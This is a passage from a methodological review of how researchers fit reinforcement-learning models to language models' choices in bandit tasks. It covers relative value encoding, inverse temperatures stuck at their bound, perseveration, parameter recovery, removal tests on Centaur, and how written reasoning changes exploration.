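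In one task, four pairs of machines had average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. In the transfer test, a player choosing between the $18 and $33 machines would take the $33 one if they had learned the averages, but the $18 one if they had learned only which machine in each pair paid more. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral strongly preferred the $18 machine when the prompt explicitly compared the payoffs in each round.

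Across all tasks, these comparisons raised accuracy from 75% to 82% in the learning phase but lowered it from 77% to 73% in the transfer test. With comparisons, models favoured the winners of the original pairs more than an ideal player would in four of the five tasks, and without them in two. GPT-4 had the strongest bias overall. In a smaller version with two pairs, it chose the $21 machine over the $18 machine only once in 57 runs.

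The comparisons added no information beyond what the listed payoffs already implied, so the models failed the invariance test. The experimenters randomised the letters and positions, so a preference for a particular letter or position cannot explain the underlying bias.

To measure the bias, Hayes and colleagues added a parameter ω to the Rescorla–Wagner update, which then learns from this quantity instead of the raw reward:

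subjective value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

The absolute value places a payoff on a scale from the lowest seen so far (0) to the highest (1). The relative value does the same using only the payoffs in the current round, so the better of two payoffs gets 1 and the worse gets 0. If payoffs have ranged from $15 to $36, a payoff of $18 next to $15 has an absolute value of 0.14 and a relative value of 1. A payoff of $33 next to $36 has an absolute value of 0.86 and a relative value of 0. The $18 machine has a higher combined value than the $33 machine once ω exceeds about 0.42.

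*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports an average ω of 0.11 with the standard prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons. Rewording the history more than doubles ω, so ω describes the model and the prompt together. The fits also included a bias towards the option listed first, which averaged 1.18 on the log-odds scale. A player with that bias picks the first of two equally valued machines 76% of the time. The best description of these models therefore combines a decision strategy with a surface pattern.

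### The planet study's explanation of rigidity

Wang and colleagues used the plain version of the learning model to explain their results from the planet task. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 played unequal games, in which planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, and equal games, in which both planets gave a reward 25% of the time.

In the equal games, the models almost always started with X, which the prompt named first. At a sampling temperature of 0, Gemini-2.5 chose X in 61% of rounds on average, but most individual games were more lopsided. In 90% to 97% of games, depending on the model, at least 80% of choices were for the same planet. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets after only 3% of unrewarded trips, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

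The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 in the equal games and between 0.17 and 0.33 in the unequal ones. Nearly all the inverse temperatures were above 4.98, close to the fitting program's maximum of 5. The one large exception was Gemini-2.5 at a sampling temperature of 2 in the unequal games, at 0.93. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so early luck leads to a lasting preference. They argue that the high inverse temperatures reflect "genuine over-determinism" rather than a distortion caused by the limit.

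### Does an inverse temperature of 5 produce rigid choices?

The effect of β depends on the units of reward, because β multiplies the estimated values. The reported totals of about 25 rewards per 100 rounds in the equal games imply that the fit counted each find as 1, rather than as 100 after the 100 gold coins in the prompt. With a count of 100, a β of 5 would make even small differences between the estimated values decisive. The fitted β also suggests a count of 1. If the values were in the tens, a β of 5 would make even one switch from a rewarding planet so improbable that the fit would have settled on a much lower β.

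Suppose a model keeps visiting X in an equal game. Its estimate for X will hover around 0.25, while Y, which has never paid, stays at 0. The softmax rule then gives the chance of switching as:

1 / (1 + exp(5 × 0.25)) = 0.22

| Games | Estimates for X and Y | Switching predicted at β = 5 | Observed switching after losses: DeepSeek, Gemini-2.5, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 and 0 | 22% | 3%, 3%, 9% |
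| Unequal | 0.75 and 0 | 2% | 2%, 1%, 10% |

The prediction would be somewhat higher right after a loss, and higher still if Y had also paid. It is roughly right for two of the three models in the unequal games, but far too high in the equal games, which are the main evidence for stubbornness. A player who switches 22% of the time would stay on one planet for 50 rounds in a row less than once in 100,000 attempts. After the opening rounds, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 stayed on one planet for the rest of the game in 62% to 67% of games.

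β would have to be about 14 to bring predicted switching in the equal games down to 3%. The reported value of 5 is therefore just the upper limit of the program's search, and the true best fit may be far higher. Wilson and Collins warn that estimates at a bound are often a sign of a problem.

The ceiling on β also affects the fitted learning rate. If a player ignores rewards and visits X in every round, a fit with β held at 5 can make this behaviour probable only by keeping the estimate for X high and steady. A learning rate near zero would leave that estimate close to 0 for much of the game, and a high one would let each unrewarded visit lower it too much. By a rough calculation, the best-fitting rate is about 0.12 in the equal games and 0.22 in the unequal ones. Both figures are within the ranges Wang and colleagues report, so a player who learns nothing could have produced the same "slow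 learning".

The models probably did respond to some rewards. In the equal games, DeepSeek nearly always started with X, yet at one decoding setting it chose each planet about half the time overall, so something must have moved it to Y in many games. A greedy player that starts with X, picks at random until one planet gives a reward, and then always chooses that planet would behave much like this. It would choose X in about 62% of rounds and switch after 2% of losses, close to Gemini-2.5's 61% and 3% under strict decoding. A softmax rule with no limit on β would approximate this player, and the learning rate would hardly matter, because a single reward keeps a planet's estimate above zero.

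A different explanation is perseveration, a tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of reward. A trace C records how often the player has recently chosen each arm, moving towards 1 for the chosen arm and towards 0 for the other. The parameter φ sets how strongly it affects the next choice:

log-odds of choosing X = β(Q_X − Q_Y) + φ(C_X − C_Y)

After a long run on X, the difference between the traces is close to 1. With β at 5 and φ at 2.2, the predicted switching rate is 3%, as observed. The greedy player would leave X if its estimate for X fell below its estimate for Y, while the perseverating player might stay anyway. Games with fixed payoffs and few switches offer little chance to tell the two apart.

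Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in discussing future work, where they suggest adding perseveration and formatting errors to the fitted model to find out whether the ceiling reflects real determinism or a misspecified model. This caveat weakens the firmer claim in their results. Yet in a follow-up on reversal learning, where the better option changes during the game, Wang et al. (2026) still describe the earlier finding as rigidity in "underlying decision processes". The low switching rates support calling the choices rigid, but they do not identify the process that produced them.

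### Repetition that looks like unequal learning

Leaving out perseveration can also make learning look biased when it isn't. Suppose a player returns to a machine after a loss out of habit. A learning model with no term for habit can explain the return only if the loss barely lowered the machine's estimated value. The fitted learning rate is then lower for losses than for gains, which makes the player look optimistic.

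In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) simulated players who learned equally from gains and losses but tended to repeat their choices (perseveration). Fitting a model without perseveration wrongly produced unequal learning rates for these players. Conversely, players with unequal learning rates and no perseveration appeared to perseverate when the model allowed only one learning rate. Fitting a hybrid model with both separate learning rates and perseveration gave the correct result for both kinds of player.

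The researchers then fitted the models to new data from people, with 143 participants in each of two versions of the task. When the model left out perseveration, people appeared to learn more from outcomes that supported their choices. This bias disappeared once the model included a trace of several past choices, but not when it included only the most recent choice. The researchers also reanalysed two published datasets that had shown unequal learning, and the effect remained in only one.

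The same doubt applies to language models. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) fitted variants of the Rescorla–Wagner model and concluded that language models learn more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones when they choose freely. Hayes and colleagues found a similar pattern. With the standard prompt, the language models' average learning rate was 0.49 for outcomes that supported the model's choice and 0.16 for outcomes that contradicted it. Their formula has a term for the option listed first but none for past choices, so a tendency to repeat choices could explain some or all of this difference.

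Their finding about relative value is less vulnerable to this problem, but could still be affected. The better machine in a pair is also the one a good player chooses most often during learning, so a habit of repeating choices would favour it in the transfer test too. Hayes and colleagues noted that unequal learning rates can lead to repeated choices. A version of their model with unequal learning rates but no relative value reproduced some of the bias, though much less than the language models showed. Fixing the choices during learning so that each machine in a pair is picked equally often would test this directly.

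### Can the fit recover a known answer?

Researchers can check a fitting method on simulated players whose parameters they set themselves, a test called parameter recovery. In an example from *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a simulated player has a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 3, and a sound method should return values close to those. If it returns 0.5 and 1, it can't be trusted with real data.

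When Wilson and Collins tried this on a two-armed bandit with 1,000 rounds, they recovered β most accurately when it was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the learning rate was also harder to recover. When β is very high, the player nearly always takes the arm with the higher estimate, so raising β further changes almost nothing. The planet games had only 100 rounds each, and their best-fitting β may well be above 10. Wilson and Collins also simulated players with a preference for one side. Fits that ignored the preference recovered both parameters much less accurately than fits that included it. The learning model fitted to the planet games likewise has no term for a preference for X, although the language models nearly always chose X first.

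Recovery shows that a method works if the player follows the assumed formula. To find out whether another formula describes the player better, researchers compare several models. A model with more parameters can fit the same choices more closely by accident, so they often use a score with a penalty, the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × log(number of choices)

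The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed choices, and the model with the lowest BIC is preferred. With 100 choices, an extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it makes those choices more than ten times as probable.

A comparison can also pick the wrong model, so researchers test it on simulated players that each follow one of the candidate models. In one such test with fairly noisy players, Wilson and Collins correctly identified those that combined Rescorla–Wagner learning with perseveration only 30% of the time. Hayes and colleagues compared eight models and identified the right one 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Even when they picked the wrong model, they nearly always identified correctly whether the player used relative values, so their evidence for relative value is better than their evidence for the model's other details.

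They also fitted each model to 29 of the 30 runs and predicted the remaining one, with similar results. This protects against overfitting, but all 30 runs used the same task and prompt. The comparison is also limited to the eight models the researchers chose, so if none of them includes repetition, the best-fitting one won't either.

### Letting the fitted model play

The best-fitting model may still be a poor one. When researchers calculate how well a model predicts each choice, they usually give it the player's real history up to that point. Even a crude model can then predict that a player who has chosen X forty times in a row will probably choose X again. A stricter check is to have the fitted model play the game from the start, using only its own earlier choices and their outcomes as history, and compare its play with the original player's.

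*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), an evaluation of Centaur, illustrates the difference with a reversal task in which one arm gives a reward 80% of the time for the first 50 rounds and then becomes the worse arm. A model that repeats past choices predicts people's next choices reasonably well. When it plays alone, it picks an arm at random and mostly stays with it, so it does not adapt when the better arm changes.

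The same thing happened with language models in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Players took the role of an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer, played by an algorithm that adapted to the player, decided whether to inspect. For DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt, a reinforcement-learning model, which learns the value of each action from its payoffs, fit the choices best. For people and GPT-5, the best fit was a model of a player who also anticipates how the employer will react.

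| Player | Winning model | Rounds spent working: real, simulated | Rounds with a switch: real, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 1.4%, 66.2% | 0.4%, 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 4.8%, 59.1% | 4.4%, 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | Anticipates the employer | 34.3%, 32.4% | 53.1%, 42.6% |
| People | Anticipates the employer | 33.6%, 35.2% | 45.5%, 47.9% |

DeepSeek almost never worked, whereas the learner fitted to its choices worked in two rounds out of three. The learner had fitted those choices best because it could predict the next "shirk" from a long list of earlier ones, which does not justify calling DeepSeek a reinforcement learner. The model fitted to GPT-5 matched its choices much better but still switched too rarely. Sohail and colleagues also found that the parameters had little meaning as individual traits for language models. People who put more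 weight on anticipating the employer switched more and earned more, but runs of the same language model with the same prompt hardly differed, so the parameters had little variation to explain.

Wang and colleagues' fitting program simulated choices for checking the fit, but their results don't compare simulated and real switching rates. The 22% calculated above suggests that the two rates would not have matched in the equal games.

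### What would justify a claim about strategy

A fit is most convincing when it accounts for an effect that is visible in the choices themselves. Wilson and Collins write that modelling is rarely informative when simpler analyses show no sign of the process being modelled. Relative value meets this standard because the preference for the $18 machine is visible without any formula. The slow learning in the planet study does not, because fitting the choices of a player who never learned would give similar estimates.

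Researchers should also compare the fitted model with serious alternatives, including repetition and a preference for the first option, and check that it behaves like the original player when it makes its own choices in the task. Guiomar and colleagues report that a behavioural model of the button task did behave like the original player, and that it also predicted choices it had not been fitted to. Passing these checks would still not show that a language model computes a prediction error, because different computations can lead to the same choices.

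In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested prediction in new conditions using three social dilemmas, games in which a player's own interest can conflict with that of the group or the environment. Their formula separates what a player values from how it chooses, with terms for repeated actions, limited planning and lapses unrelated to value. When fitted to one dilemma, the formula kept some predictive power in the others. Preferences estimated from separate, standard choice tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the dilemmas.

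A fit that has not passed such tests can still be a useful summary. The rise in ω from 0.11 to 0.26 summarizes thousands of choices in one comparison between two prompts, and that comparison holds whether or not the models calculate anything like ω. For the planet study, the raw switching rates are a better summary because they show how rarely the models switched, while the fitted parameters imply a rate of 22%.

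## Is the model doing the task or reproducing learned patterns?

Fitting a choice model to a game assumes that the player's choices depend on what happened in that game. A language model's choices can also depend on its training, because psychologists have published many of these experiments with the correct answers and the mistakes people usually make. It could therefore give the expected answer without working it out from the prompt. To check for this, researchers change or delete part of the prompt and see whether the answers change as they should.

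### Famous vignettes with small changes

Binz and Schulz ran into this problem with the 12 vignettes they gave GPT-3 in 2022. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made a common human mistake in the other six. All 12 answers counted as human-like under this lenient standard, which accepts both the right answer and the usual wrong one. When a vignette had only those two options, they added an implausible third, but a random answer to these vignettes would still have counted as human-like two times out of three.

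They then found small changes that tripped GPT-3 up:

| Vignette | Answer to the original | Change | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Which ones test the rule that a vowel has an even number on the back? | A and 7 (correct) | The cards appear as 4, 7, A, K | A and K |
| A bat costs $1.00 more than a ball. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 (the common mistake) | "The bat costs $1.00 more than the bat" | $0.10 |
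| In a city, 15% of cabs are blue and 85% are green. How likely is it that a cab in an accident had a certain colour? | Roughly correct | The question asks about a black cab | 20% |
| Two of four pills are deadly. Would a man have died without taking one of them? | Correct | The pills become objects that switch on a machine | Some wrong answers, with contradictory explanations |

The bat-and-ball answer looks most like recall, because it fits the famous puzzle and not the sentence in the prompt. But a person who took the second "bat" for a typo might give the same answer. Recall alone can't explain GPT-3's answers to the card puzzle. If GPT-3 had memorised "A and 7", it would have been right again after the cards were reordered. Its correct answer must have depended partly on the usual order of the cards, which is irrelevant to the puzzle.

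Binz and Schulz picked these changes because they caused errors, so the examples don't show how often an ordinary rewording would cause an error. The examples also show little about current models. A correct answer from a newer model would be even harder to interpret than one from GPT-3, because the newer model's training data may include the altered vignettes as well as the originals.

### What random trials leave familiar

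Binz and Schulz therefore turned to tasks in which a program generates the trials. In the trader game, each trip has four possible results (two planets, with or without crystals), so 20 trips can produce 4²⁰, or about a trillion, different records. Hardly any of them can have appeared in the training data, so a model can't have memorised the right choice for each.

The text around the trials is much less novel. Textbooks explain the bandit problem, and psychologists have reused the same phrases about slot machines and the same story about spaceships in many studies. The solution, also well known, is to try every arm and then mostly choose the best one, while sometimes choosing arms that are still unfamiliar. A model that recognises the problem can apply this solution to numbers it has never seen.

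Such a model would be responding to the rewards rather than reproducing a surface pattern. But it might use the solution only when the prompt resembles a textbook, in which case a test with slot machines would be a poor guide to how it chooses suppliers. OLMo may be an example, since it tried more arms in Austin and colleagues' bandit story than in their stories about fields and clothes.

Newer models may also have learned what the experimenters expect to find. The early studies are online with their prompts and results, as is Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices that people made in psychology experiments. A model trained on this material could reproduce a typical human pattern it had learned, even if it would not behave that way in an unfamiliar task.

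One way to test for this is to change a rule so that the textbook solution fails. Suppose the trader prompt adds that a planet never has crystals on the trip after a successful visit. Returning to a planet that just had crystals is usually sensible, but under this rule it is always wrong. A model that returns has either overlooked the new rule or applied the familiar solution despite it. Asking in a separate prompt whether that planet can have crystals on the next trip would help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter can also keep the rules but describe the game without mentioning slot machines, planets or bandits, to see whether the model still uses the same strategy.

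### The evidence for Centaur

The clearest dispute about learned shortcuts concerns Centaur, the language model trained on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They added new weights to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained these weights on Psych-101, where each text is a transcript of one person's session. The weights were trained to predict only the person's choices, not the rest of the transcript.

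In a bandit task, a chat model chooses an arm itself, whereas Centaur predicts which arm a particular person chose next. If that person keeps making the same mistake, an accurate prediction includes the mistake. Evidence that Centaur uses a shortcut is therefore not evidence that a chat model does.

Training a model as an assistant also changes how well it predicts human choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-following models with their base models and found that the instruction-following models predicted slightly worse, by about 0.1 standard deviations on average. In the Qwen family, this gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

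The Centaur researchers scored each prediction by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The average score can be converted back to a typical probability (a geometric mean), which is easier to read. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models, the formulas psychologists use for each task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
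|---|---|---|---|
| New people in experiments used for training | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story: the two-step task with magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New structure: a bandit with three arms | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain: logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The training data included the two-step task with spaceships but not with carpets. It also included two-armed bandits and bandits with more than three arms, but no three-armed bandits.

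Predicting new people in familiar experiments is the least demanding test of a model. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models smaller than Centaur on Psych-101. With enough trainable weights, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new people as well as Centaur did with 70 billion. Size mattered much more in experiments that were not in the training data.

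The other tests are more persuasive, but a model that had mainly learned people's habits could also do well on them. People who tend to repeat their choices will probably do so whether the task involves spaceships or carpets, and whether it has two arms or three. To find out whether Centaur uses the task or only the habits, researchers need tests in which the two lead to different choices.

### Removing the task

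Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tried to do this with four tasks. In one of them, people learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. Every trial in the transcript describes a tree, the person's decision to plant or reject it, and the resulting points. Liu and Ding changed the prompts in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the transcript.
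- They deleted everything except the person's choices, leaving a list of letters.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J at every choice, whatever the rest of the text contained.

Liu and Ding argued that a model that understands the task should fall to about chance after either deletion and should always answer J when told to. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did in all four tasks without instructions, and in all four when told to always answer J. With only the list of letters, it did so in two of the four. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. But in every task, Centaur did better with the original prompt than with any altered version, so it must have used some of what they changed.

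Deleting the instructions is a weak test because the transcript still contains much of the task. In the garden example, it records that the person rejected a tree, got 0 points and would have got 50 by planting it. A reader could work out the goal from a few such lines.

The order to output J conflicts with Centaur's training, although it seems like a stricter test. The transcript after the order shows a person who keeps pressing other keys. Centaur was trained to make the best prediction, which here is that the person will keep ignoring the order. The first choice in the transcript would be a fairer test, because the person has not yet disobeyed at that point.

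Liu and Ding's comparison with cognitive models is also easy to misread, because they used the four tasks in which Centaur had its largest lead over those models, and the cognitive models do very badly in some of them. Oh and Gobet reran Centaur on these and other tasks with parts of the prompt removed. The table gives their scores as typical probabilities, with Liu and Ding's four tasks first. In the last column, the prompt contains only the person's past choices and a sentence naming the possible answers.

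| Task | Guessing | Cognitive model | Centaur, full prompt | Centaur, no instructions | Centaur, choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees in two gardens | 50% | 40% | 61% | 61% | 50% |
| Learning several related tasks | 33% | 35% | 57% | 52% | 44% |
| Judging from several cues | 11% | 15% | 32% | 30% | 14% |
| Bandit with 30 related arms | 3% | 6% | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| Bandit with four drifting arms | 25% | 41% | 49% | 43% | 42% |
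| Two-armed bandit | 50% | 66% | 74% | 70% | 63% |
| Two-step task (three experiments) | 50% | 55% | 60% | 59% | 32% |

In the garden task, the cognitive model does worse than guessing, which means always giving each answer a 50% probability. Beating this model after the instructions are removed is therefore not evidence of a clever shortcut. The past choices alone give no better predictions than guessing in this task, as expected if the right decision depends on the tree.

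In the bandit task with four drifting arms, by contrast, Centaur predicted people slightly better from their past choices alone than the cognitive model did with the rewards included. This is partly because the cognitive model was not fitted to the people it had to predict. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* points out that this puts it at a disadvantage, since psychologists usually fit such models to each person. A long record of choices shows how often someone switches arms, and Centaur can use this even when the rewards are missing.

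In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed the information needed to do two tasks, such as the rewards in the 30-armed bandit, but kept the person's past choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models. In other tasks, they kept the task description but removed the past choices, so Centaur had to predict each trial in isolation. It then did worse than the cognitive models.

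Any good predictor should get worse without a person's earlier choices, because they are often the best available evidence of what that person prefers. The second result is therefore less damaging than it sounds, but it still shows that Centaur needs those choices for much of its advantage. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Centaur predicts people mainly by working through the task.

### A wider removal test

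Oh and Gobet extended the test to 27 experiments, using eight of their own smaller models. They first deleted the instructions. Next they replaced the details of each trial with phrases such as "some points", while keeping the layout of the text. Finally they deleted the trial descriptions and left only the choices. For each step they calculated how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

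share kept = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt)

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the person's choice. Guessing among k options gives a loss of ln k, which is 0.69 for the two-armed bandit. Centaur's loss on this task is 0.30 with the full prompt and 0.46 with only the choices. With only the choices, it therefore keeps (0.69 − 0.46) / (0.69 − 0.30) = 0.59, or 59%, of its advantage over guessing.

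On average, Oh and Gobet's models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing when the instructions were removed. The share fell to −12% when the trial details were hidden and to −26% when only the choices were left, both worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither the past choices nor the layout of the text is enough to explain the models' success.

That is a fair conclusion for the average experiment, but it doesn't hold for most bandit experiments. In the same test, Centaur itself predicted better than chance from the choices alone in ten of 12 bandit experiments, although only barely in one. It did much worse than chance in all three experiments with the two-step task.

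Some of the scores below chance probably come from the test itself, because hiding the details of a trial can also hide which options are available. In the two-step task, people choose first between ships and then between aliens. A model that doesn't know which choice comes next may give much of its probability to an option that isn't available. The chance baseline assumes a guess between the two available options, which requires knowing what they are. A score below this baseline therefore doesn't show that the model had been using the rewards.

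The altered text can also mislead a model. In two experiments, the models predicted people's behavior better when Oh and Gobet deleted the trials than when they kept the trials but hid the details. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models treated placeholders such as "some points" as real information. Since the training data contained only complete transcripts, a removal test measures the effect of unfamiliar text as well as missing information.

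Another of their tests avoids this difficulty by keeping all the text and shuffling the earlier trials. Shuffling hardly changed the trained models' predictions in an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent of the others. It did change them, as it should, in an experiment where people choose between money now and money later and each offer depends on the previous answer. This is good evidence that the models can adapt to the structure of a task, but it comes from only two experiments, and neither is a bandit task.

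### Predicting a person and playing the game

A model that predicts a person's choices can rely on the earlier ones because the person keeps making new ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* tested how Centaur plays when the only past choices it can see are its own. In the reversal task, the better arm becomes the worse one halfway through, and a simulated learner served as the standard. Centaur predicted this learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it adapted to the reversal less well. In some runs it stayed with the same arm to the end.

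Centaur may keep choosing the same arm because it was trained to predict people's choices. After it has picked one arm forty times, the transcript looks like that of a person who never switches. The natural prediction is another repeat, which strengthens the pattern.

The Llama in this comparison was the instruction-following version, which is a chat model. It played more like the simulated learner than Centaur did, but predicted the learner less accurately. This is direct evidence that findings about Centaur may not apply to chat models, even those from the same family.

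In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, players match cards by colour, shape or number and must work out the new rule when it changes. Centaur kept using a wrong rule more often than people did, but it also abandoned correct rules more often. Repeating the last rule would explain the first error but not the second. Choosing the same key again could explain both, because that key can match the next card by a different rule, or by none.

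The evidence on exploration is mixed. The Centaur researchers also had their model play the horizon task, and reported that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points per choice against 52.8) and showed similar directed exploration. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* found that Centaur did not respond to the number of remaining choices as people do, and did not get better at picking the best machine over six choices. Similar earnings are weak evidence of a similar strategy, so the disagreement about exploration matters more. The first analysis estimated the model's preference for the less familiar machine, while the second counted how often it chose the best one, so the obvious next step would be to apply both measures to the same simulated games.

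### How the Centaur researchers have responded

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the Centaur researchers did not answer questions about Liu and Ding's findings before publication. It also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study. Burr thought the critics had "done enough to shift the burden of proof" but had not refuted the wider project, because they tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the intact prompt.

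In the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did on experiments outside its training, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This makes it less likely that Centaur merely memorised the training experiments. But people's habits also carry over from one experiment to another, so the result does not show which parts of the prompt Centaur uses.

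*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction is not an explanation, and that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition. This further objection would stand even if Centaur used every part of the prompt. It matters to psychologists who want a theory of the mind, but less to someone who only wants to know what a person will choose next.

### What removal tests prove

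When a model predicts well without the task, the remaining text must contain enough information to allow that accuracy. The model may still use the task when it is present. Suppose a person has chosen arm J in nine of ten rounds, and J has also given higher rewards. Both facts suggest that the person will choose J next. A predictor that uses both facts and one that uses only the past choices will both still answer J after the experimenter deletes the rewards.

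A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. The model may have lost information it was using, or the altered prompt may be unlike anything in its training. One remedy is to train a second model on the shortened prompts from the start. If the second model predicts people well from their choices alone, the choices contain the information needed to do so, whether or not the first model could extract it.

A test is more informative when two cues disagree. If J is the person's usual choice but K has paid more, a predictor that follows habit will predict J and one that follows reward will predict K. For a model that predicts people, the right answer is whatever people do in such rounds, so the experimenter has to compare its predictions with human choices in those rounds specifically. Averages over all rounds can hide the difference, because habit and reward agree in most of them.

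### Testing a chat model

With a chat model, the experimenter can write the whole history, and the right answer depends on the goal in the prompt, so there is no need to compare the model's answers with a person's. Suppose the trader prompt lists six past trips to planet X, one of them successful, and two to planet Y, both successful. The table shows what three kinds of model would choose next.

| Prompt | Follows the goal and the rewards | Repeats the most frequent planet | Copies the planet named most often with "100 crystals" |
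|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Y | X | Y |
| Goal reversed: bring back as few crystals as possible | X | X | Y |
| Outcomes changed: X succeeds on five of six trips, Y on neither | X | X | X |
| Outcomes hidden | No preference, or Y to learn more about it | X | No preference |

The original prompt distinguishes a model that follows the rewards from one that repeats the most frequent planet. Only reversing the goal distinguishes a model that follows the rewards from one that links planets with the word "crystals". After the reversal, a model that does the task should switch from Y to X, even though the history stays the same.

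A reversed goal is a better test for a chat model than Liu and Ding's order to output J. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so most would probably obey that order. A model can do so without considering the rewards, so its obedience doesn't show how it would choose under the normal goal. With the reversed goal, the model must still compare the planets' records to find the right answer.

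The experimenter should use many histories, swap the planets' names and the order in which the prompt mentions them, and record the probabilities of X and Y if the provider makes them available. These probabilities can show an effect even when the answer stays the same.

If the experimenter deletes the instructions, a chat model may ask what the user wants, which is a reasonable response to an unexplained list of trips. Centaur did not have this problem. The experimenter should count such replies separately, because treating them as invalid or as random choices would make the instructions look more important to the decision than they are.

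## Does written reasoning change the strategy?

A chat model can answer a bandit prompt with a single letter or write pages of reasoning before it chooses. Researchers control this with an instruction such as "Do not explain", a limit on reply length, or the model's reasoning setting. The history and the goal stay the same, but a model that writes first has far more opportunity to work out what the history implies.

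### One token or several pages

To answer in one token, a model must read the history, compare the options and choose a letter in a single pass through the prompt. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can list the rounds, count the wins and choose from the totals, because each sentence it writes becomes part of its input. Guiomar and colleagues give two answers that show this difference. In their task, one of four buttons turns red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time, and the player must name the biased button after a series of tests. In one game of 15 tests, A turned red in three of four tests, C in five of seven, and B and D in one of two each.

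With reasoning set to low, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote that C had come up red twice, and answered C. With reasoning set to high, it listed all 15 results, counted them twice and correctly answered A. Each red result multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5), and each green result multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1 / 0.5). A came up red three times and green once, which gives it a weight of 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17. C came up red five times and green twice, which gives it a weight of 1.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.76. B and D have weights of 0.36 each. A therefore has a 44% chance of being the biased button, and C has a 29% chance.

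Reasoning also changes what a choice probability means. The chance that a model picks arm a now averages over everything it might have written first:

P(a | prompt) = Σ P(z | prompt) × P(a | prompt, z), summed over possible reasoning texts z

If 70% of a model's reasoning texts conclude that option A is better, and the model always follows its conclusion, it will choose A 70% of the time. A researcher who records only the choices might call the other 30% random exploration, even though each of those choices followed from written reasoning.

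A ban on reasoning can also handicap a model. *TextBandit* suppressed written reasoning to get clean answers, but Qwen3-8B kept trying to reason and took exceptionally long. Its score may reflect the effect of the ban as well as its ability to learn from rewards. But longer answers do not guarantee better exploration. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' five-armed game, asking GPT-4 to reason did not by itself reduce its suffix failures.

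### Reasoning in a stable and a drifting bandit

Zhang and colleagues varied how much language models reasoned in two tasks that people had already played. In the stable task, players choose between two arms with fixed average payoffs for ten rounds per game, and 45 people played 20 games each. The drifting task is the four-armed bandit, which 31 people played for 300 rounds. The researchers either told GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to answer without explaining or told them they could "think out loud". They set o3-mini's built-in reasoning to low or high, and turned Gemini 2.5 Flash's off or on.

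They then fitted a choice model to each player:

P(arm k) ∝ exp(β × (Q_k + φS_k + ρR_k))

Q is the estimated payoff of an arm, S is the uncertainty about that estimate, and R is 1 for the arm chosen in the previous round and 0 for the others. φ measures directed exploration. People's φ in the stable task was about 1.08, so they treated an arm with five extra points of uncertainty as if its estimated payoff were 5.4 points higher. A lower β means more random exploration. Each pair in the table gives the figure without reasoning first and the figure with reasoning second, except that the first figure for o3-mini is with low reasoning.

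| Player | φ, stable | Regret, stable | φ, drifting | Regret, drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26 → 0.11 | 13.5 → 12.7 | −8.0 → −10.5 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 → 1.67 | 11.0 → 15.7 | −6.1 → −2.8 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 → 2.55 | 10.9 → 16.6 | −4.4 → −3.5 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
| o3-mini | 1.20 → 2.56 | 11.9 → 14.1 | −6.6 → −4.2 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
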